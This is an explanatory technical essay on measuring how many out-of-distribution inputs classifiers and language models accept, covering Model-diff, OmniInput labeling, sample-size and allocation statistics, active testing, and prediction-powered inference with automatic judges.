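Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-diff*, use tempering to compare two language models without a test set. For each model, they take the set of all texts of a fixed length whose NLL lies in a chosen range, such as 2 to 4. They sample texts from model A's set, reweighting so that every text in it is equally likely, and run model B on the same texts. Then they swap the models and repeat. For every sampled text, they record D, the NLL from A minus that from B.

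The method compares the sizes of the two sets using the texts that belong to both. Suppose that 80 of 100 texts sampled from A's set are also in B's, and that 200 of 300 texts sampled from B's set are also in A's. The shared texts then make up about 80% of A's set and 67% of B's, so B's set is about 1.2 times as large as A's.

The researchers tested the method on two small models trained to write eight digits whose sum is divisible by 30. There are only 10^8 sequences of eight digits, so they could enumerate them all. They split each model's set by which of the two models gave the lower NLL. The estimated sizes of the four parts were in the ratio 1.00 : 0.75 : 0.55 : 0.75, and the true ratio was 1.00 : 0.72 : 0.56 : 0.73. Sampling text from one of the models at T = 1 without reweighting gave the wrong distribution, because it favored texts with a low NLL.

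The reported ratios also limit how many texts the two sets can share. If a text is in both sets and B gives it the lower NLL, it is among the texts from A's set with a positive D. If A gives it the lower NLL, it is among the texts from B's set with a negative D. The overlap can't be larger than these two groups together. Calculating the relative sizes and this limit from the published ratios gives:

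| Models A and B | Length | Size of B's set relative to A's | Overlap, as a share of A's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digit models | 8 digits | 0.74 | at most 74% |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 25 tokens | 1.02 | at most 3% |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 100 tokens | 30 | below 1% |
| Llama-7B and Llama2-7B | 25 tokens | 1.6 | at most 2% |

Most of the sampled texts could help set the scale for the digit models, but only a few percent could for the larger models. The successful test was therefore much easier than the real comparisons.

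The result for 100 tokens is also inconsistent. Every text sampled from the set for GPT-2 small or GPT-2 medium had an NLL at least 0.25 higher under the other model. The calculation needs texts from each sample that belong to both sets. If both samples were representative, these shared texts would have similar NLL differences between the models in each sample, but the differences have opposite signs. At least one sample must therefore be unrepresentative, perhaps because the sampler explored only part of a very large set, so the factor of 30 isn't reliable.

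The differences in D may be more useful than the sizes. Liu and colleagues added a little random noise to the weights of GPT-2 small and compared the copy with the original. The noisy copy gave a higher NLL to almost every text, whichever model it came from. When they compared two distinct models, each gave a higher NLL to the other's texts. They propose the first pattern as a clue that someone has disguised a copied model by adding noise. They tested two noise levels on one model, so it is unclear whether the pattern would persist if the copy were trained further.

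### Larger networks and larger inputs

Llama-7B and Llama2-7B, with about 7 billion parameters each, are the largest networks in these experiments. For these two models, the samplers covered only a narrow band of NLL values, from 3.5 to 4.5. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^113 possible texts of 25 tokens (the natural log of this count is 259 nats). This input space is much smaller than the space of MNIST images, even though the two models are thousands of times larger than the networks used on MNIST.

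The color photographs in CIFAR-10 have 3,072 values each, which gives an input space of about 17,000 nats. To explore more of this space, Liu and colleagues switched to a sampler that changes many pixels at once. They also made it move in one direction through the output values until it reached the highest known output, then turn back. These rules help the sampler cover the range of outputs, but they make each proposal depend on the history of the run, so it is harder to show that the counts are unbiased.

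A classifier with ten classes has ten logits, so the researchers had to choose a single output to sample. They used the natural logarithm of the confidence in one class, which is 0 at full confidence and negative otherwise. Values near 0 were common across the input space, unlike the MNIST network's positive logits. The choice of output may explain part of this difference. A bin from −0.1 to 0 contains every image with a confidence above about 90%, whereas logits would spread the same images over many bins.

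*Density of States in Neural Networks* uses Wang-Landau sampling to estimate how many settings of a network's weights produce each value of the training loss. This estimate is useful for studying how networks learn, but it doesn't give the number of inputs that a trained network accepts.

Liu and colleagues name ImageNet-sized photographs as a goal for future samplers. The natural log of the number of possible images of that size is about 835,000. A 1% error in an S of that size would change the count by a factor of e^8350, which is more than the number of possible 28 by 28 grayscale images.

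## From counts to precision and recall by labeling samples

The output distribution ρ(z) counts class members along with OOD inputs. If a digit classifier accepts 10^300 images as 7s, ρ(z) is the same whether they are all readable 7s or all static. To find N(λ), people have to look at a sample of the accepted inputs and judge how many belong to the class.

OmniInput combines these judgments with the counts. Liu and colleagues first described the method in 2023, revised the paper in 2024 and published a journal version in 2025.

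### Labeling each output bin

The procedure starts from the output of a sampler such as Wang-Landau or parallel tempering:

1. Estimate ρ(z) for each bin of output values, and keep a sample of the inputs in each bin. Every input in a bin should have the same chance of selection.
2. Ask annotators to study the training set, so that they know what the class looks like.
3. Ask them to score each sampled input from 0, for one that doesn't belong to the class at all, to 1, for a perfect member.
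4. Average the scores in each bin. The result is the precision per bin, r(z).
5. Multiply r(z) by ρ(z) to estimate the number of class members in the bin.

If a bin contains 10^12 images and r(z) is 0.3, about 3 × 10^11 of the images are class members and 7 × 10^11 are OOD inputs. The annotators may have looked at only a few dozen of the images in the bin.

### Precision and relative recall

Precision at a threshold is the share of accepted inputs that belong to the class:

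precision(λ) = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z),

where both sums cover all bins with z ≥ λ. The remainder, 1 − precision, is the share of acceptances that are overconfident. The number of accepted OOD inputs is

N(λ) = Σ (1 − r(z))ρ(z).

For language models, whose output is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the sums cover bins with z ≤ λ instead.

These formulas count an input with a score of 0.5 as half an input. As a result, r(z) is 0.5 both for a bin where half the images are perfect 7s and half are static, and for a bin where every image is a smudge that might be a 7. Only the first bin is half OOD inputs in the ordinary sense. An investigator who wants to report the number of failures should therefore ask for yes-or-no labels, or publish the distribution of scores along with the average.

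Recall is the share of all class members that the classifier accepts:

recall(λ) = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / M,

where M is the number of class members in the entire input space. Nobody knows M, because finding it would take a perfect classifier and a way to count what it accepts. But M is the same at every threshold and for every classifier, so the numerator is enough to show that one threshold has twice the recall of another. Liu and colleagues therefore use the numerator alone, which gives recall up to an unknown constant. It can't show whether a classifier finds 90% of all possible 7s or one in a billion.

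The acceptance rate R(λ) doesn't have this problem if the investigator has sampled a complete input space. Nearly all possible images are OOD, so dividing N(λ) by the size of the input space gives R(λ) almost exactly, as long as the estimate of ρ(z) is accurate.

### A three-bin example

Suppose a classifier's outputs above a logit of 5 fall into three bins:

| Logit | Inputs, ρ(z) | r(z) | Class members | OOD inputs |
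|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| 6 to 7 | 10,000 | 0.6 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| 7 to 8 | 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 10 |

At a threshold of 5, the classifier accepts 1,010,100 inputs, of which 106,090 are class members, so its precision is 10.5%. The plain average of the three r(z) values is 53%, about five times the precision, because it weights the r(z) value for 100 inputs the same as the one for a million.

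Raising the threshold increases precision but loses most of the class members:

| Threshold λ | Precision | Recall relative to λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.5% | 100% |
| 6 | 60.3% | 5.7% |
| 7 | 90.0% | 0.08% |

Real counts are available only as logarithms, so the investigator subtracts the largest S(z) among the accepted bins from each accepted bin's S(z) before taking exponentials. This divides every count by the same factor, which cancels out of the precision.

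### The most populated bin sets the precision

In the example, precision at each threshold is close to r(z) in the lowest accepted bin, because that bin has by far the most inputs. Liu and colleagues give this approximation for any case where ρ(z) differs greatly between bins.

The error of the approximation is easy to bound. Let r* be the value of r(z) in the most populated accepted bin, and let s be the share of accepted inputs in all the other bins, whose average score is r′. Then

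precision = (1 − s)r* + s·r′,

which differs from r* by s(r′ − r*), and so by at most s. In the example, s is 1% at a threshold of 5. On the MNIST network in the Wang-Landau experiment, whose reported counts fell far more steeply, s would be too small to matter.

Labels from most bins therefore have no effect on the precision at a given threshold. An investigator who has already chosen λ should label inputs from the most populated accepted bin, which is usually the one just above λ. Hundreds of labels at higher logits would show how the classifier behaves on its most confident inputs but would not change the precision.

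Precision is also less sensitive than a count to errors in S. An error of 40 nats over the whole range would ruin a count, but it doesn't change the precision as long as the same bin remains the most populated by a wide margin. So the impossible gap of 5,500 nats in the MNIST experiment doesn't by itself invalidate a precision calculated from the same kind of run. Unrepresentative samples would invalidate it, because they would make r(z) wrong.

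Recall is more sensitive to sampling error than precision, because it depends on the product r(z)ρ(z). Suppose one bin has 10^12 inputs, 1% of them class members, and the next has 10^8 inputs, half of them class members. The first bin contains 10^10 class members, 200 times as many as the second. But a random sample of 30 inputs from the first bin has a 74% chance of containing no class members. In that case, the investigator would set r(z) to 0 there and count only the 5 × 10^7 class members in the second bin. The estimated precision would be too low by only about one percentage point, but the estimated recall would be 200 times too low.

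The precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as λ varies, becomes hard to read for the same reason. In the example, two of the three points lie in the leftmost 6% of the graph, so the area under the curve depends on how the investigator interpolates between points. Joining them with straight lines gives an area of 0.38. Lowering the threshold gradually through each bin, assuming r(z) is constant within the bin, gives 0.15. The areas reported for the same classifier in two papers could therefore differ by more than a factor of two, even with no mistakes in sampling or labeling. A table of r(z) and S(z) for each bin would let readers calculate precision at whatever threshold they use.

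### Image classifiers with good test scores

In the 2023 version of the work, Liu and colleagues applied OmniInput to several MNIST networks. All of the networks had near-perfect test accuracy, but their precision over the input space ranged from almost zero to high, so test accuracy doesn't determine this precision. The networks differed in design and training, and with one network of each kind, it isn't possible to tell which difference mattered. Liu and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept, not a conclusive study of training methods or architectures.

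The same version reported almost zero precision for a CIFAR-10 network that distinguishes airplanes from automobiles, although the network classified 93.34% of test photographs correctly. The sampler's estimate of the network's output distribution, ρ(z), had not converged. If r(z) is zero in every accepted bin, this doesn't affect the result, because precision is then zero for any ρ(z). But the result still depends on whether the sampled images represent their bins, and a sampler that hasn't converged may have missed some kinds of image in a bin.

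When precision is near zero, labeling samples can also miss large improvements. Suppose a network accepts 10^1000 images of static, 10^600 nearly black images that show nothing, and 10^300 readable digits. Training it to reject static might remove the first group, much as Hein and colleagues trained networks on noise images. N(λ) would fall by a factor of 10^400, but precision would rise only from 10^−700 to 10^−300, and annotators would score every sampled image 0 before and after the training. The investigator has to compare the counts as well as the precision to see whether such training is working.

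### Keywords instead of reviews

The movie-review classifier DistilBERT is a similar case in text. It accepts strings of unrelated words if they include a few favorable ones. Liu and colleagues sorted its sampled 66-token inputs into 15 bins of about 200 texts each. The classifier also accepted 10-token strings of the same kind, including one that begins "brave searing vivid".

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. A classifier learns the probability of each class given that the input is a review. The objective doesn't train it to estimate how probable the input itself is, so it isn't trained to give word lists a low score. They argue that a model for open-ended inputs also has to learn the distribution of the data, as generative models do. This explanation is consistent with the softmax function having no "none of these" option, but the experiment doesn't test it,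 since it includes no generatively trained sentiment model for comparison.

The precision depends on what the annotators are judging. Many of the sampled strings contain more praise than criticism, so an annotator who scores only sentiment might give them a high score, while one who judges whether the text is a favorable review would give them 0. The instructions should ask whether the text is a favorable review, because that is the right question for counting OOD inputs.

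### Precision of language models

For language models, Liu and colleagues first tested OmniInput on an eight-digit model like those in the Model-diff test. The sampled values of ρ(z) and r(z) were very close to those from a full enumeration. A simple calculation replaced the annotator, so the test supports the sampling and the formulas but provides no evidence about human labels. M is also known here, which is rare. About 3.8 million sequences have a sum divisible by 30, so an investigator could calculate actual recall.

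They then asked how understandable the texts are that GPT-2 and Llama assign a high probability. The 25-token texts from GPT-2 small repeat a few words when the NLL is below 2, and they are hard to understand when it is above 5. Liu and colleagues therefore chose a range of NLL values for each comparison and labeled only the texts in that range:

| Models | Length | NLL range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
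| GPT-2 small and medium | 25 tokens | 2.0 to 4.0 | High precision for both, with no clear winner |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 100 tokens | 4.0 to 5.0 | Low precision for both, with medium ahead almost throughout |
| Llama-7B and Llama2-7B | 25 tokens | 3.5 to 4.5 | Higher precision for Llama-7B, with a similar range of recall |

The upper end of each range strongly affects these results. The model assigns a probability of e^(−25z) to a 25-token text with an NLL of z per token. The model's own texts are therefore most likely to have the NLL at which ρ(z)e^(−25z) is largest, which is where S rises by 25 nats per unit of NLL. The bins are 0.1 wide, so around that value each bin has about 12 (e^2.5) times as many texts as the one below it, and the highest bin in the range contains about 92% of the accepted texts. For 100-token texts, the factor between neighboring bins is about 22,000 (e^10),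 and the highest bin contains practically all of the accepted texts.

Extending the range upward would thus replace the precision at the old limit with r(z) in a new bin of less fluent text. Extending it downward would barely change precision at the thresholds already in the range, because the repetitive texts there are relatively few. The range for 100 tokens starts at the NLL where the range for 25 tokens ends, which may partly explain the low precision at 100 tokens. The two rows therefore don't show how length alone affects precision.

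The range also complicates the Llama comparison. If Llama2-7B, the newer model, gives fluent sentences a lower NLL than Llama-7B does, the range from 3.5 to 4.5 will contain more of its weaker texts. The result would reflect how the two models scale their outputs rather than how well they separate fluent text from nonsense. Choosing each model's range to contain the same share of a collection of human-written sentences might make the comparison fairer.

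The label measures whether a text is understandable, not whether it is true or safe to publish. Some texts from GPT-2 small with an NLL around 3.5 gave a company's name and an address, and a web search suggested that the address wasn't the company's. Others contained email addresses. Liu and colleagues raise both as possible signs of invented facts or leaked training data. A system meant to reject invented addresses would need a different label, and its precision on the same samples could be much lower.

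### Checking the samples against the model's own writing

For a language model, the investigator can check r(z) without the sampler. The model generates texts of the same length and NLL equally often, because they have the same probability. The investigator can therefore generate texts using the model's full vocabulary, keep those whose NLL falls in a narrow bin, and have annotators score them. If the sampler has explored the bin properly, their average score should match r(z). Like the direct count from a model's own texts, this check works only for common NLL values.

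This would be especially useful for the 100-token texts. Liu and colleagues found that most of the sampled texts in the labeled range are repetitive and not fluent, and they speculate that the NLL of a whole text may not reflect a model's ability to choose the next token. If the texts that GPT-2 writes at the same NLL are just as repetitive, the low precision is a real property of the model. If they are more varied, the sampler probably kept drawing one kind of text, which would also explain the inconsistent set sizes for these models in the Model-diff experiments.

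All of these networks are small by current standards, and the findings apply to the particular networks tested. In the 2025 version, Liu and colleagues report using OmniInput on OLMo, an openly released language model, and on several versions of GPT-2, DistilBERT and computer vision models. They say the method needs only a modest amount of human labeling.

### Putting two models on one scale

Precision can be computed without a common scale because any constant factor in ρ(z) cancels. For relative recall, Liu and colleagues get the necessary common scale from the inputs that both models map into the chosen range, as in Model-diff.

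In their example, the first model places 500 inputs in the range, the second places 200, and 100 inputs are in both sets. A random sample of 50 from the first set should include about 10 of the shared inputs, and 50/10 = 5. A random sample of 50 from the second should include about 25, and 50/25 = 2. The ratio of 5 to 2 matches the true ratio of 500 to 200, although we can't determine the size of any set from either sample.

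Multiplying each model's count by its precision gives its relative recall. Suppose annotators find that 20% of the inputs the first model accepts are class members, compared with 90% for the second. Their relative recalls are then 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The second model accepts 1.8 times as many class members, even though it accepts fewer inputs overall.

A second model also gives an upper limit on the first model's unknown recall. In the full counts, the two models accept 100 and 180 class members, so at least 180 exist and the first model's recall is at most 100/180, or 56%. The investigator can calculate this limit from the relative values alone, as 1.0/1.8. Adding more models can lower the limit but not raise it.

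This comparison is imprecise if the models share few inputs. Even in this example, where the shared inputs make up 20% and 50% of the two sets, the ratio of 2.5 has a standard error of about 0.8 with 50 samples from each set. The two Llama models shared at most 2% of Llama-7B's set, so a sample of 50 texts from it would contain at most about one shared text on average, and often none. Comparing the recall of such models requires thousands of independent samples, or a narrower range in which the models agree more often.

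Each model's precision is computed from different inputs. Liu and colleagues defend the fairness of this comparison with the example of two models that search the internet for fluent sentences. One returns sentences that repeat the same words, and the other returns three fluent sentences and two noisy ones. Both had the same task and the same sentences to choose from, so the comparison should measure the difference in what they chose. This is a good defense for precision, which describes the inputs each model accepts, but it doesn't show how each model would score the other's mistakes. Liu and colleagues leave that to future work, because inputs that dominate a bin for one model may be a negligible part of any bin for the other.

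### Labeling the texts on which two models disagree

Model-diff offers a partial solution. Liu and colleagues propose grouping its sampled texts by D, the NLL from model A minus the NLL from model B. Annotators would score a sample from each group, and each group's average score would be weighted by the number of texts in the group, as OmniInput does with bins of z.

Suppose annotators label texts for which D is below −0.5 and find that only 10% are understandable. The other 90% are nonsense, so B's lower confidence than A's is justified. If 90% were understandable, B's confidence would be too low. Liu and colleagues also use recall, and consider B's lower confidence reasonable if both precision and recall are low for these texts.

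The same approach could compare two image classifiers on OOD inputs. The investigator would sample images that classifier A accepts, run classifier B on them, and label only those that B rejects. Images that both accept add equally to both counts, so they don't affect the difference between the two values of N(λ). Calculating that difference also requires a sample of images that B accepts and A rejects, on the same scale as the first sample.

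## How many labels are needed and who can supply them

The labeling effort for OmniInput, which Liu and colleagues call modest, depends on the number of bins and the number of labels per bin. In the 2023 version, the precision-recall curve for one model with 40 bins stabilized at 40 to 50 labels per bin, or 1,600 to 2,000 in all. Their check of a CIFAR-10 network covered 299 bins of about 100 images each, or about 30,000 in all. At five seconds per image, one person would need less than three hours to label 2,000 images and a full working week to label 30,000.

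A curve of the estimate against the number of labels can level off before the estimate is accurate. The average of 50 labels includes the first 40, so it can't move far from their average. The typical change between 40 and 50 independent labels is only half the standard error at 50.

### Sampling error and disagreement between annotators

In their experiments with language models, Liu and colleagues labeled 30 texts per bin. If r(z) is 0.25 and the labels are yes-or-no, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.08. If the labels are instead scores between 0 and 1, the error can be smaller but not larger.

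Two people also labeled the same texts in six bins. Each bin's average score fell between 0.19 and 0.26, and the reported spread between annotators was 0.01 to 0.05, so the choice of texts may matter more than the choice of annotator. The six averages are closer together than yes-or-no labels on 30 texts would usually produce. The annotators therefore probably gave many middle scores, and the true sampling error may be well below 0.08.

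Similar averages can hide disagreement about individual inputs. Two annotators who each pick a quarter of the texts at random have the same average, and they agree on 62.5% of the texts by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two annotators agree on 85% of the texts, kappa is 0.6, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare labels. If each annotator marks 1% of the images as digits, they agree on about 98% of the images even if they choose at random.

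Disagreement affects some results more than others. For example, raising r from 0.19 to 0.26 increases the estimated number of class members in a bin by 37% but reduces the number of OOD inputs by only 9%.

An investigator with money for 60 labels can have one person label 60 inputs or two people label the same 30. The first option gives a more precise average, because each new input reduces both sampling error and the effect of annotators' random mistakes. Only the second option shows how much the annotators disagree. A reasonable compromise is to label a random tenth of the inputs twice and the rest once. None of these options corrects a bias that all the annotators share, such as one caused by vague instructions. Liu and colleagues advise caution where people hold significantly different views, because human labels then no longer provide a clear standard.

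### Samples that repeat one another

The formula for the standard error assumes independent inputs, but a sampler such as Wang-Landau produces each input by changing the previous one. If the correlation between the labels of successive inputs is ρ and fades geometrically with distance, n inputs are worth about

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, 200 inputs are worth about 11.

Liu and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their language-model samples, but this leaves near-duplicates. The five 66-token texts they print for the movie-review classifier all have "dazzling textual" as their second and third words. Independent draws from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens would almost never match this way, so the texts probably share an ancestor. Five such texts give less information about the bin than five unrelated ones would.

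The investigator can measure the effect by running several samplers from unrelated starting points. With ten runs and 20 labels from each, the standard error of the overall average is the standard deviation of the ten run averages divided by √10. This accounts for any correlation within a run. If every label is 0, the run averages don't vary and the method fails, so it is safer to count each run as a single draw.

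### Rare good inputs among countless bad ones

Suppose a bin contains e^4000 images and annotators find no recognizable digit among 200 independent samples. By the zero-failure limit of 3/n, digits make up less than 1.5% of the bin, with 95% confidence. At least 98.5% of the images are therefore OOD inputs, so the labels determine their number to within 1.5%, apart from any error in the estimate of ρ(z).

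The same labels barely narrow down the number of digits, because 1.5% of e^4000 is still about e^3996. Reducing that upper limit to e^3000 would take about 3 × e^1000 labels, all of them negative.

A lower limit on the number of digits in the bin has to come from something other than labels. One clear 7 has at least e^1880 readable variants, as calculated earlier from small shifts in its pixels. If a real 7 and most of its variants fall in the bin, it contains between about e^1880 and e^3996 digits. No feasible amount of labeling can narrow that range much. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that good inputs may exist but be too rare to appear in the samples. Labels can therefore show that failures dominate a bin, but a recall of zero calculated from them means only that the sample contained no class members.

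### Dividing the labels among the bins

To estimate precision at one threshold, the investigator should put more labels in the bins that contribute most to the error. If bin b holds a share W_b of the accepted inputs and gets n_b labels, the variance of the estimated precision is

Σ W_b² r_b(1 − r_b)/n_b.

For a fixed total number of labels, this is smallest when n_b is proportional to W_b√(r_b(1 − r_b)), a rule called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

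A whole curve needs a different division. Precision at each threshold depends mostly on the lowest accepted bin, so every bin matters at some threshold. Making n_b proportional to r_b(1 − r_b) gives all the bins the same standard error. For the three-bin example in the previous section, 300 labels would divide as follows:

| Logit | Share of accepted inputs | r(z) | Labels for precision at λ = 5 | Labels for the whole curve |
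|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 99.0% | 0.1 | 295 | 64 |
| 6 to 7 | 1.0% | 0.6 | 5 | 172 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.01% | 0.9 | 0 | 64 |

At a threshold of 5, Neyman allocation gives a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. With 100 labels per bin, the error would be 3.0 points, and reducing it to 1.7 would take almost three times as many labels. Dividing the labels to estimate the whole curve gives a standard error of about 3.7 points at every threshold.

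Both rules need r_b, which the labels are supposed to measure, so the investigator first estimates it from a small pilot, such as 20 labels per bin. If a bin's pilot sample contains no class members, setting r_b to 0 would give that bin no further labels, even though the true r_b could be several percent. Estimating r_b as (k + 1)/(n + 2), for k class members among n pilot labels, avoids this and gives 4.5% for 0 out of 20.

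### Choosing which inputs to label

An operator who has a log of real inputs can weight them individually instead of by bin. This helps most when the inputs of interest are rare. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that with random labeling, the variance of estimated recall is

G(1 − G)/(Nε),

where G is the recall, N is the number of labels and ε is the share of class members in the data. Estimating a recall of 80% with a standard error of 5 points takes 64/ε labels. That is 64,000 if one input in a thousand belongs to the class, and 64 million if one in a million does. Estimating an accuracy of 80% to the same precision takes 64 labels, however rare the class.

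An earlier method by the same researchers reduces the number of labels by importance sampling. Marchant and Rubinstein (2017), in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, tested it on the problem of deciding whether records in two databases refer to the same thing. One of their test pools has 149,747 pairs of records and only 45 matches, so random labeling finds about one match in 3,300 tries. OASIS works as follows:

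1. Sort the pairs into groups by the classifier's score, and use the scores to guess the share of matches in each group.
2. Draw a pair, favoring the groups where a label should reduce the error most.
3. Have a person label the pair, and update the estimate for its group.
4. Correct for the uneven selection with importance weights.

OASIS estimates the F-measure, which combines precision and recall. It needed up to 83% fewer labels than existing methods when non-matches outnumbered matches by about 3,000 to 1, but it had no advantage over them on a dataset of tweets with equally common classes. Sorting the pairs into groups and sampling each group in proportion to its size did little better than random labeling, because such a sample still contains very few matches.

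OASIS must give every group some chance of selection, or the estimate may never converge to the true value. In the experiments, one draw in a thousand was made at random from the whole pool, so 5,000 draws would include about five of these. As with other importance sampling, a project with an ordinary number of labels can still miss a kind of failure that the scores don't reflect.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) extend the approach to whole precision-recall curves. With 5,000 labels on a pool of product listings, their estimated curves stayed close to the true one, while curves estimated from randomly chosen listings varied so much that the researchers call them essentially useless.

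### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, choose inputs with the help of a surrogate, a second model that predicts what the human label will be. The method draws an input with a probability proportional to the loss that the surrogate expects, so it favors inputs on which the tested model is probably wrong. A plain average of those labels would overstate the error rate. The researchers correct this by multiplying the loss on the m-th labeled input by

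v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1),

where N is the size of the pool, M is the number of labels and q_m is the probability with which the method chose that input. If every remaining input is equally likely, all the weights are 1. With 100 labels from a pool of 1,000, the first input gets a weight of 0.19 if the method made it ten times as likely as random sampling would. It gets a weight of 9.1 if the method made it a tenth as likely.

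To count accepted OOD inputs, the investigator can set the loss to 1 for an accepted input that is OOD and 0 for everything else. The surrogate then has to predict which accepted inputs are OOD. The classifier under test can't do this well. If it accepts inputs with over 99% confidence, then by its own estimate each one has less than a 1% chance of being wrong, including the static. Kossen and colleagues generally advise against using the tested model as its own surrogate, because the two can never disagree. They found that a different type of model can work better, such as a random forest for evaluating a neural network.

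*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for large models. The surrogate is a language model that sees a few labeled examples in its prompt and needs no further training. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for evaluating a model ten times its size. Across four text-classification datasets, the median reduction in the estimates' squared error was 32% compared with random labeling. Random labeling would therefore need about 1.5 times as many labels to match it.

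Active testing did worse than usual in one case, which Berrada and colleagues traced to a large number of wrong labels in the dataset. The surrogate probably predicts a low loss for a mislabeled text, so the method seldom selects it. When the method does select it, the text has both a large loss and a large weight. An annotator who mislabels an obvious input could distort a count of rare failures in the same way.

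Repeatedly resampling the weighted losses from a single run also gives an estimate of the error. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. The method is useful as a diagnostic, but the tests used ordinary classification losses, and resampling can't reveal a rare failure that is absent from the labeled inputs.

### Automatic scores and judges

Replacing people with a program would remove most of the cost. One candidate is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common score for image generators. It runs two sets of images through a network named Inception and compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of the network's internal features:

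FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)).

A lower FID means two sets of images are more alike, so an investigator could use it to compare the images in each bin with real digits.

The Inception network learned from photographs, so its features may not capture what makes a digit readable. FID also gives one score to a whole set of images, so even a better version couldn't show which images in a bin are OOD. A set of clear 1s that all look alike can get a poor score because it lacks the variety of the real digits.

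The labels could come from an automatic judge, a model that labels each input separately. But if the judge was trained on ordinary images, then images of static are out-of-distribution for it too. Since images that fool one network can also fool another, the judge may make the same mistakes as the classifier. The investigator therefore has to measure the judge's errors on the kinds of input that need labels.

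### Correcting an imperfect judge

Take a log of one million accepted inputs, of which 1,000, or 0.1%, are OOD. A judge flags 90% of the OOD inputs (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the others (its false-alarm rate). The share it flags is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 99.9% = 1.09%,

nearly eleven times the true rate. Of the 10,890 flagged inputs, 9,990 are genuine class members, so 92% of the flags are false.

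If the investigator knows the sensitivity s and the false-alarm rate f, the flagged share a gives the true rate:

(a − f)/(s − f).

With the correct values, the estimate equals the true rate of 0.1%. If the investigator assumes a false-alarm rate of 1.1% instead of 1%, the estimate is −0.01%, which is impossible. If they assume 0.9%, it is 0.21%, about twice the true rate. Measuring the false-alarm rate with a standard error of 0.1 points takes about 9,900 human labels on genuine class members, which still leaves an uncertainty as large as the 0.1% being estimated.

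Human annotators make false alarms too. If an annotator mistakes one in a thousand images of static for a digit, the estimated r(z) will be about 0.001 in a bin that contains no digits, which would be a serious error in an estimate of recall.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many machine labels with a few human ones without separate estimates of sensitivity and false alarms:

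1. Run the judge on all N inputs and average its labels.
2. Have people label a random sample of n of these inputs.
3. For each input in the sample, subtract the judge's label from the human label.
4. Add the average of these differences to the average from step 1.

The differences correct the judge's bias, whatever its cause. If N is much larger than n, the variance of the result is roughly the variance of the differences divided by n. The method therefore saves labels when the judge is usually right.

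Suppose 30% of the inputs in a bin are class members and the judge disagrees with people on 5% of the inputs, equally often in each direction. With 500 human labels, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point. Without the judge, the same precision would require about 2,100 human labels.

The method does badly when failures are rarer than the judge's mistakes. In the log with 1,000 OOD inputs, human labels alone vary little, because almost all of them are 0. Subtracting the judge's labels adds about ten false alarms for every real failure. A tuned version of the method multiplies the judge's labels by a factor chosen to minimize the variance, in both the full average and the differences. Here the best factor is about 0.08, which nearly ignores the judge. Estimating the number of OOD inputs in this log with a standard error of 10% would take:

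| Method | Human labels |
|---|---|
| Correcting the judge's count, with known sensitivity | 555,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 500,000 |
| Random sample, no judge | 91,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 85,000 |
| All flagged inputs and a sample of the rest | 21,000 |

If the judge's false-alarm rate were 0.01% instead of 1%, the tuned method would need about 80% fewer labels than a random sample. A judge can therefore replace most human labels only if it raises false alarms much less often than the classifier fails.

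The last method in the table uses the judge only to decide which inputs people label. People label all 10,890 flagged inputs and find exactly 900 OOD inputs among them. They then label a random sample of about 9,800 unflagged inputs to estimate how many the judge missed. This resembles active testing, where a poor surrogate wastes labels but doesn't bias the estimate. Berrada and colleagues likewise found that weighting real labels works better than averaging the surrogate's predictions when the surrogate is fixed and needs little compute.

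The sample of unflagged inputs would contain about one OOD input on average, so the investigator should report an exact binomial interval for the unflagged inputs. If the sample contains none, the judge could still have missed up to about 300 OOD inputs, and the whole log could contain up to about 1,200. Skipping the unflagged inputs would save nearly half the labels, but the count would then leave out every kind of failure the judge can't recognize.
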